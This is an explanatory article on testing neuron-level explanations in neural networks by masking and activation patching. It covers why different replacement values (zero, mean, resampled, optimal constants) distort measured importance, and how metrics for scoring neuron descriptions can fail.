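# Testing neuron-level explanations by masking, and how unstable models mislead the test

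## What a neuron explanation claims and how masking tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Part of the work is identifying neurons, the small numerical units inside a network, and describing what they respond to or do. For example, researchers might describe one neuron as responding to years, or a few hundred others as making a verb agree with its subject. Such a description is called a neuron explanation. To test it, researchers often switch the neurons off while the network runs and observe how the output changes, which is called masking or ablation.

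Masking resembles the lesion study, an older method in neuroscience, and shares some of its difficulties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, yet the song recovers after a permanent lesion. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate effect is a poor measure of what the region contributes.

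### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. The MLP block expands its input into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original length.

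A neuron, or unit, is usually one of those hidden values just before the projection back down, but Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word to a single dimension of any component's output. The choice matters in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for a behaviour when they counted the hidden values than when they counted the numbers that leave the MLP block. The models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) contain between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each.

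The blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each of them adds its output. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after layer *i* is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where *a* is the output of the attention block, *m* the output of the MLP block, and the starting value is the embedded token. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before a block reads it. In a common version, RMSNorm, each entry $x_i$ becomes $x_i/\sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{x^2}}$, that is, the entry divided by the root mean square of all the entries (the small constant ε prevents division by zero). Two consequences follow for masking. Whatever a neuron contributes in an early layer stays available to every later layer, and a change large enough to alter the overall size of the stream also rescales everything else that the later blocks read.

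### Active, used, or carrying out a task

On its weakest reading, the statement that a neuron represents years is a claim about activity. It means that the neuron is active when a year appears in the text and inactive otherwise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines this claim exactly. It treats an explanation *E* as a set of strings and requires that, for every test input *q*, the activation *a*(*q*) is above zero if and only if *q* belongs to *E*. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the test inputs would include the four years and also strings such as "pizza", because the claim fails if the neuron is inactive on one of those years or active on something else. The evidence is observational, since it comes from running the model on ordinary text and recording the activations.

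A stronger reading is that the model uses the neuron for the concept, meaning that later layers read its value and the output depends on it. The neuron's activity does not establish this, since a site can hold information that no later layer uses. Hu and colleagues point to human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, although only some of those representations predict how people categorise. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that searching for decodable information can lead to the wrong place in a language model. The site from which a cue is easiest to reconstruct tends to be early in the network and close to the cue's own tokens, whether or not later computation uses the information there.

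Testing a claim about how the model uses a neuron therefore requires an intervention, preferably one with a specific predicted result. Huang and colleagues propose running the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" while setting the neuron to the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year for this task, the model should answer 2001. An answer of 2024 counts against the explanation, though not decisively, because the neuron might still carry the year in some other task.

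The most ambitious claim is that a small set of neurons, called a circuit, together carries out a task such as subject–verb agreement. Showing that these neurons affect the output is not enough to support this claim. The model should fail at the task when the experimenter masks the circuit (necessity) and still perform it when the experimenter masks everything else (sufficiency). Li and Subramani note that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, so masking the circuit should also harm the claimed task more than it harms other tasks (specificity).

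People easily mistake evidence for one of these readings for evidence of another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this mistake using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has separate rungs for associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A description that predicts a unit's activity on new text shows only an association. Masking is an intervention, but it shows only that masking these units in this way changed the model's behaviour on these prompts. It does not show that the behaviour resides only in these units, or what the units compute. Hu and colleagues describe the latter gap as the distance between causal relevance and causal role.

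### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's computation, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had been confusing the two and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

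Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For neurons, this means that checking a description against the texts that activate the neuron most is not enough to show that it is faithful. Conversely, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a faithful explanation may look odd, since a model can solve a problem by a method that no person would choose.

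Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, someone can always find inputs on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. Faithfulness also can't be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ across tasks and models. A usable proxy must at least be able to produce evidence against the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses. Masking can meet this condition. If an explanation claims that certain units produce an output, and masking them leaves the output unchanged, that is evidence against the explanation, though how strong it is depends on the details of the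 procedure.

### One masking experiment, step by step

Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent".

The researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural openings for each of four sentence types to estimate how strongly each neuron's value affects the preference for the right verb form. They kept the highest-ranking neurons as the candidate circuit. They then reran the model on 40 held-out pairs per sentence type, masking the selected activations by replacing each with that neuron's average over a dataset, while the rest of the network computed as usual. Finally, they compared the logit difference in the altered and intact runs. This is the raw score the model gives to the correct verb form minus the score it gives to the other form.

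Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the comparison in general form as

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where *M* is the intact model, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the same model with the units *A* masked, and *P* is a measure of performance. For Li and Janson *P* is a loss, so a positive gap means damage. With accuracy or a logit difference in its place, damage shows up as a negative number. They compute the loss against the intact model's own predictions rather than against correct answers, which fits the advice of Jacovi and Goldberg: an explanation should account for the model's mistakes too, and correct answers bring in human ideas of what the model ought to do.

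Each step involves choices, and the replacement value allows the most. Zero masking, the simplest option, sets the activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning for most units, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that it usually lies outside the conditions that occur in training, unless the training itself involved dropping layers at random. Mean masking inserts the unit's average value. Resample masking inserts the value the unit takes on another input drawn at random, and the experimenter averages the effects over many draws. These last two methods can insert very different values. If a neuron has an activation of 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, mean masking sets it to 5, a value it never takes, while resampling sets it to 0 or 10, which are normal values for the neuron but may be wrong for the current input. Every method both removes information and inserts something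 in its place, and Li and Janson call the two resulting kinds of damage deletion and spoofing.

A poorly chosen reference value can spoil the comparison. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which concerns attention heads, masking about a thousand heads with one reference value pushed the residual stream away from any input the late layers had received before. As a result, the test could not distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones. It could distinguish them when the reference value was an average over closely matched prompts.

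The metric needs similar care. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Accuracy misses any effect too small to change the top answer, then attributes the whole change to whichever unit happens to push it past that threshold. They trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can also mislead, which matters for masking. When a model initially favours a wrong answer, any indiscriminate damage that flattens its preferences also lowers the wrong answer's score, which looks like an improvement.

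### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Masking a unit with zero or an average removes everything it carries about the input. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on another, chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, inserts some of them while running the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share their language, grammar and the kind of fact they call for, so a shift points to units that deal with the landmark, but the test misses units that matter equally for both prompts.

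Patching can run in either direction. Writing values from the altered prompt into the original run shows which units are necessary for the behaviour, while writing values from the original prompt into the altered run shows which units are sufficient to restore it. If a later unit C fires only when both A and B do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring one is enough, and corrupting only one has no effect. An experimenter who patches one unit at a time, in only one direction, will therefore miss A and B in one of these two cases.

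For whole circuits, the usual measure of sufficiency masks everything outside the set and asks how much of the performance remains. Arora and colleagues use the score

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* is the average metric for the circuit alone, *m*(*M*) its value for the intact model and *m*(∅) its value with every candidate unit masked. If the intact model has a logit difference of 4, the fully masked one has 0 and the circuit alone has 3.6, the score is 0.9. They call the score faithfulness, a narrower sense of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's. Masking the circuit itself, with the same normalisation, gives a counterpart for necessity that should come out near zero. About 200 neurons brought both scores close to their ideal values.

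Such a score always depends on which parts of the network the experimenter leaves unmasked. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same formula to arithmetic but masks only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving all attention heads and earlier layers untouched. A high score there means that the chosen neurons suffice when the rest of the network is largely intact, which is a weaker result than "sufficient" suggests.

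Measurements can show that a set of neurons is sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 short prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons kept, the sufficiency score averaged 1.01; it can exceed 1 because some of the masked neurons had been suppressing the expected word. Masking those 20 neurons instead cut the probability of the expected word to a median of 12 per cent of its intact value, whereas masking 11 random neurons in one of the prompts changed almost nothing. For some prompts, however, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but masking it left much of the word's probability intact, which suggests that other neurons supported the same word.

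*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the corresponding point for a simplified one-block model, in which ablation removes a unit's contribution through the weights. The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its contribution differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on how large the contribution is on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. In the worked case, patching any single unit flips the output, but ablating any single unit produces only half the change needed to flip it. Redundancy causes this mismatch, so finding that a unit is dispensable does not show that it does nothing.

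A performance gap, or the lack of one, can mislead in three ways. Masking may damage the network in general, so performance collapses whichever units are masked. Later parts of the network may compensate for the loss, so units that the intact model relies on look unimportant. And a masked network may still perform the task using a mechanism that the intact model does not use, so a circuit can pass the test without explaining how the intact model works.

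## Why damage after masking does not equal importance

Some of the drop in performance after masking may come from the value researchers insert in place of the original one, yet they often read the whole drop as a measure of how much the model relied on the masked units. In a large model, it is hard to separate the damage caused by losing the original value from the damage caused by the inserted one, so it helps to begin with a network small enough to calculate by hand.

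### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that a network sorts inputs into two equally common classes. It contains a neuron *a*, whose value is 11 on every input of class 1 and 9 on every input of class 0, and a second cue *c*, which is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. The network combines them into a score,

$$s = (a - 10) + 3c,$$

and answers "class 1" whenever the score is positive. The intact scores are 1 + 3 = +4 and −1 − 3 = −4, so every answer is correct. The neuron provides one point of each four-point margin and the cue provides the other three. The network does use the neuron, but it could classify every input correctly without it.

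Zero masking, by contrast, sets *a* to 0, which changes the scores to −7 and −13. Both are negative, so the network answers "class 0" every time and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet the information in *c* is still there, and the scores for the two classes are still six points apart. Accuracy falls because the constant −10 in the formula suits a neuron whose values lie close to 10, which makes zero an extreme value for this neuron rather than the absence of a signal.

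Mean masking sets *a* to 10, which gives scores of +3 and −3. The margin shrinks from four points to three because the neuron's one-point contribution is gone. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so it is misleading here too, wrongly suggesting that the neuron does nothing. Resample masking, which sets *a* to 9 or 11 at random, gives the same scores on average.

| Value in place of *a* | Score, class 1 | Score, class 0 | Accuracy | Average squared change in score |
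|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +4 | −4 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | −7 | −13 | 50% | 101 |
| Mean (10) | +3 | −3 | 100% | 1 |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | +2 or +4 | −4 or −2 | 100% | 2 |

The last column lets us separate the sources of damage. If a constant *k* replaces the neuron's value, the average squared change is 1 + (*k* − 10)². The 1 is unavoidable because no constant can equal both 9 and 11. The other term depends only on the experimenter's choice of *k*, and is 100 when *k* is zero. Resampling gives an average squared change of 2 because half the time it inserts the other class's value.

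Now suppose the network also has a later unit that computes max(0, 8 − *a*). On natural inputs *a* is 9 or 11, so this unit is always at zero. Under zero masking it jumps to 8, and the effect depends on its weight in the score. With a weight of +1, the scores become +1 and −5, and accuracy returns to 100 per cent. With a weight of +2, they become +9 and +3, and the network always outputs "class 1". With a weight of 0, it always outputs "class 0", as before. These three networks behave identically on every natural input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them, and training on such inputs does not favour any of the three weights. Yet zero masking gives different results for the same neuron. Mean masking avoids the problem here because it sets *a* to 10, which makes 8 − *a* negative and keeps the later unit at zero.

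### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson define deletion as the loss of information about the current input that later computation would have used, and spoofing as the effect of any information the replacement value inserts. A measure of importance should capture only deletion. But the replacement value may also lead the model to treat the input as though it were a different one. Or it may conflict with the information remaining in the rest of the network, so that the model processes the input in a way it never processed any training input. Later activations can then become incoherent, because nothing in training ensured a reasonable response to such conflicts.

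Their example of the difference is a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels and depends entirely on one component. It gives the first label a probability of 1 on one input, and the second label a probability of 1 on the other. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual loss for comparing probabilities, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

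The inserted value in this example is normal, since the component takes it on half of all inputs. Spoofing can therefore occur without distribution shift. The reverse is also possible. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always produces a combination that would almost never occur naturally. If that were enough to invalidate a test, no masking experiment would be valid. They argue that an unnatural combination does no harm when later computation responds to the new value as it would have to the old one.

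Training with dropout could remove the problem. This common technique sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. Zero masking should then measure the effect of deleting a unit fairly accurately. But retraining a model to make it easier to test produces a different model. Li and Janson add that dropout favours networks that spread the same computation over many units, which makes each unit look less important and makes behaviours harder to locate. For a model that already exists, the experimenter can only choose a better replacement value.

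### Optimal masking

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have performed on a task without a given component. To answer this, the experimenter may change only the component's value, and the replacement must be statistically independent of the current input. Zero masking, mean masking and resampling all meet this condition. Adding random noise to the original value does not, because part of the original remains. Patching from a matched prompt also fails, because the choice of prompt depends on the input.

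Among the methods that meet the condition, they choose the one that does least damage. Optimal masking (they call it optimal ablation) replaces the component *A* with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on an input *X*, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when the component has the value *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The function *g*(*a*) is then the average damage done by the constant *a*. The intact model has zero loss by this measure, so *g*(*a*) is also the performance gap.

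The proof that no other qualifying method gives a smaller gap is short. Let some method draw its replacement value *V* from any distribution, independently of *X*. Because of this independence, the average loss on those occasions when *V* equals a particular number *a* is just *g*(*a*). The method's overall gap is therefore an average of values of *g*. None of these is below the minimum, so their average can't be either:

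$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_V[g(V)] = \Delta.$$

The argument requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. Otherwise, the method could choose a suitable value for each input, and at the extreme it could reinsert the original value and do no damage.

Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the optimal gap is due to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information than the other replacements. In the worked example, with squared change as the loss, the optimal constant is the mean and the optimal gap is 1. Spoofing adds 100 to this gap under zero masking and 1 under resampling.

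The mean is the best constant for masking when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance, as in the worked example before the silent unit was added, but not in general. Language models contain many nonlinear steps, and there the mean can be arbitrarily bad. Even a mean that is harmless on average can be unsuitable for particular prompts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), mean masking of two attention heads that copy names was neutral for the typical pair of prompts, but it fell outside the range of natural values for 8 per cent of the pairs with one head and 40 per cent with the other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses similar objections, including that the mean removes variation the model may depend on, but defends mean masking as a workable compromise because a stricter test was much harder to pass.

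There is no formula for the optimal constant in a real model, so Li and Janson searched for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They masked the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so the results do not describe what happens when a single neuron is masked.

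| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, about 89 per cent of the damage from zero masking was avoidable without giving the model any information about the input. The figure was 67 per cent for mean masking and 82 per cent for resampling. If Li and Janson interpret this avoidable damage correctly, most of the damage measured with these methods came from spoofing.

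The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. The last column compares each method's ranking with the ranking from patching between prompts that differed only in their names, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods when such prompts are available. Optimal masking came closest to that ranking, and zero masking was furthest from it. The agreement is encouraging, but patching from matched prompts can also spoof, so its ranking is not an independent measure of what the components do. The choice of replacement also affects how whole circuits are ranked. On a task about comparing years, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the score misranked 4.4 per cent of circuit pairs with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zero masking.

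### What a fitted constant can hide

A small optimal gap is good evidence that the model could do without a component, but weaker evidence that the model does not use it. A large optimal gap may still include some spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component always carries strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value for it. If later units in the worked example responded very strongly to any value of *a* other than 9 or 11, the only safe constants would be 9 and 11, and each of them indicates a particular class.

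They also concede that the fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. Suppose the worked example has a different silent unit, which computes max(0, 10 − *a* + *c*) and adds its value to the score. On natural inputs the unit is at zero, because 10 − 11 + 1 and 10 − 9 − 1 are both 0. If *a* is fixed at 9, the unit rises to 2 on class 1 inputs, and the score is −1 + 3 + 2 = +4. On class 0 inputs it stays at zero, and the score is −1 − 3 + 0 = −4. The masked network reproduces the intact scores exactly, so the optimal gap is zero and the neuron appears to contribute nothing. Yet the neuron supplies a quarter of the margin on natural inputs, and the unit makes up that quarter only when *a* is fixed.

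Li and Janson think this is unlikely to happen often when the task is complex, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That is plausible for units that are inactive on all text. But masking experiments typically use a narrow set of prompts, and a unit that is inactive on those may be active on other text. Keeping such a unit wastes no capacity, and setting it to a fitted constant could still make it useful for the task.

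Their circuit results raise a related difficulty. Earlier researchers worked out a circuit for the name task largely by hand, and Li and Janson searched automatically for better ones. Under the other replacement methods, the search found smaller circuits with gaps 84 to 85 per cent below that of the manual circuit. Under optimal masking, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29 per cent lower. They argue that this favours optimal masking, because a circuit based on a detailed understanding of the model should contain most of what matters.

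Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, give reason to doubt that premise. They tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When they masked everything outside the manual circuit with fitted constants, the circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on virtually every prompt the model answered correctly, but on only 10.0 per cent of those it got wrong. Mean masking reproduced 15.2 per cent of the errors and resampling 40.6 per cent. An average loss can miss this failure because the errors are rare. One test set contained 225 in 26,000 prompts. When they restored 63 omitted combinations of attention head and token position, the share of errors reproduced under mean masking rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, with almost no loss on the correct answers. The manual circuit had evidently left out computation that the model uses.

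Zhang and colleagues show that the replacement with the lowest loss can be the one under which a circuit explains the fewest of the model's errors. Their results do not show that resampling is the more faithful method. Resampling also reduced agreement on the correct answers to 91.2 per cent, and when there are only two names to choose from, a disturbance that causes more mistakes will reproduce some of the model's own mistakes by chance. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the manual circuit reproduced the most errors with fitted constants.

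### Why swapping single neurons produces unnatural states

Fitting a constant reduces spoofing, but it does not keep the network in states that occur naturally. Taking the replacement from a real input does not either. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved this for patches that swap individual neurons between inputs.

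In their simplest case there are two neurons, whose values are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Suppose that the natural points for one class fill a disc with centre (*m*₁, *m*₂) and radius *r*. One input lies at the right-hand edge, at (*m*₁ + *r*, *m*₂), and another at the top, at (*m*₁, *m*₂ + *r*). Now copy the first neuron's value from the right-hand input into the top one. The result is (*m*₁ + *r*, *m*₂ + *r*), whose distance from the centre is

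$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

The patched state lies outside the disc, even though both inputs belong to the same class and each neuron has a value it takes naturally. If the two inputs lie at random points on the disc's edge, half of all swaps end up outside it.

Grant and colleagues then ask which natural regions always contain the result of a swap. An experimenter can start from a natural state that has a chosen value for the first neuron, copy in a chosen value for the second from another natural state, and continue until every neuron has its chosen value. If no swap ever leaves the natural region, it must contain every combination of individually possible values. Among convex regions, which have no holes or dents, only a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes does this. The natural states of correlated neurons in a trained network are unlikely to form such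 a box.

The theorem guarantees that some swaps will leave the natural region, but it does not show how many will or how far they will go. In the worked example, every swap between the classes leaves it. The natural states are (*a*, *c*) = (11, +1) and (9, −1), and swapping only the neuron's value gives (9, +1) or (11, −1), neither of which occurs naturally. The silent unit max(0, 10 − *a* + *c*) is 0 in both natural states but 2 at (9, +1), even though 9 and +1 each occur naturally.

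Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in Llama-family language models. They used three kinds of intervention that act on directions or whole activation vectors instead of masking single neurons. All three produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differ from one another. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the conclusions drawn from such experiments, because some departures from the natural region make no difference.

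### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call any departure from the natural states a divergence, and count it as harmless if it does not affect the claim under test. The simplest harmless divergence is one that does not change the next layer's output. If the layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, and the intervention adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and all later computation is unchanged.

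They also construct a case in which the next layer does depend on the altered value, but only on its sign. Suppose this value is usually around 5 on one group of inputs and around 1 on another, and a second value in the network also differs between the groups. Copying a 1 into an input from the first group creates a pair of values that never otherwise occur together. The output does not change because the sign is still positive, so the experimenter can correctly conclude that the layer uses only the sign.

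A divergence is pernicious if it produces the result by a route that the network does not take on natural inputs. The synthetic case in Grant and colleagues has four input values, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "class A" if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural states. To turn class B inputs into class A, the experimenter uses a common intervention and adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

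| State | Input values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

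The intervention succeeds in both cases, but this does not confirm that the difference vector captures how the network recognises class A, because the output alone does not show which units changed the answer. In case 2 the answer changes through $u_1$, which the network uses for natural class A inputs. In case 1 it changes entirely through $u_3$, which is silent on all four natural states.

One possible remedy is to move the altered state to the nearest point between the natural class A states. In case 1 this switches $u_3$ off again, and the answer no longer changes, which confirms that the original success depended on the silent unit. But the corrected state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A states, and its sum is also 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. Staying between natural states therefore doesn't guarantee natural behaviour, and neither does mean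 masking.

Another of their constructions involves patching a single neuron. The output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, and on natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel. For the state (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is +1. Another natural state is (3, 3, −1, −1), and replacing $h_2$ with its value from that state, 3, changes the output to −1 and reverses the decision. Setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who altered the two neurons one at a time would call each decisive, although together they have no effect on the decision for any natural input. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation like this unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions.

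A divergence can also cause errors later, in a context that the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the three-unit network. For the altered input in case 1, the network answers "class C" when the sum of the signal and $u_3$ exceeds 1.25. With the signal at 0.5, the sum is 1.0 and the intervention appears to work as intended. With the signal at 0.9, the sum is 1.4 and the answer switches to class C, which no natural input would produce at that signal level. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and repeating the test in varied contexts, though they concede that nobody can check every context.

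Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change *v* for which *Wv* = 0 leaves the layer's output intact but alters the individual products of activation and weight inside the layer, so it could invalidate a claim about those products. Grant and colleagues offer no general way to identify the harmful cases, and distance from the natural states is a poor substitute. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that this distance did not reliably reveal successes that depended on pathways they had planted in language models. However, unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed almost no sign of relying on abnormal unit activity.

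## Checking neuron descriptions against activations and against masking

A large network has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. A typical description is a short phrase such as "days of the week". Researchers can test a description by comparing it with the neuron's activations or by intervening on the neuron, and it can do well on one test and badly on the other.

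### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the text excerpts on which a neuron was most active and asked what they had in common. GPT-4 then received only its own description and some new excerpts, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. This step is called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$,

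$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sigma_s}\cdot\frac{(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sigma_a},$$

where the bars denote means and the sigmas standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted the method to image classifiers. Their simulator is SigLIP, a model trained to match text with images. It estimates the probability that each of 10,000 test images contains the described concept. They argue that the describing and simulating models should be different, because if one model does both jobs and misinterprets a phrase the same way twice, the phrase gets too high a score.

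In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, descriptions from three earlier methods had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng's descriptions, which are weighted sums of several concepts, reached 0.38. A single phrase often describes only part of what activates a neuron. For example, one neuron in that layer is most active on snow and skiing, but it is also moderately active on dog-like animals.

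The earlier methods missed such secondary roles because they concentrated on the highest activations. To find out how much these roles matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for every image. The 0.2 per cent of images with the highest activations accounted for only 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect, and the top half accounted for 77 per cent. Zero masking probably makes the effect look more evenly spread across images than it is. When a neuron's activation is close to its average, mean masking would have almost no effect, but zero masking still moves the activation from about its average to zero.

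### Two sanity checks for the metrics

Correlation is one of many ways to score a description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, rewrote the evaluation methods of 19 studies in a common form. Each method compares a neuron's activations over a set of inputs with labels marking which of those inputs contain the concept, and a metric measures how well the two match. They then tested whether the metrics would detect seriously wrong labels.

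Both tests start from labels that describe a neuron correctly. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds false positives at random until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. It must do so on real neurons and on idealised ones whose activity matches a concept perfectly.

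To see how metrics fail, suppose a neuron is active on exactly the ten inputs out of 10,000 that contain its concept. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which label and activity agree. Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of active inputs that are labelled, and precision as the share of labelled inputs that are active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are both labelled and active, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.

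| Metric | Correct labels (10) | Half missing (5) | Twice as many (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Adding or removing labels barely changes accuracy, because nearly all inputs neither have the label nor activate the neuron. Recall can't be used to detect extra labels, nor precision to detect missing ones. Researchers often check a description by showing people the images that most activate the neuron and asking whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet".

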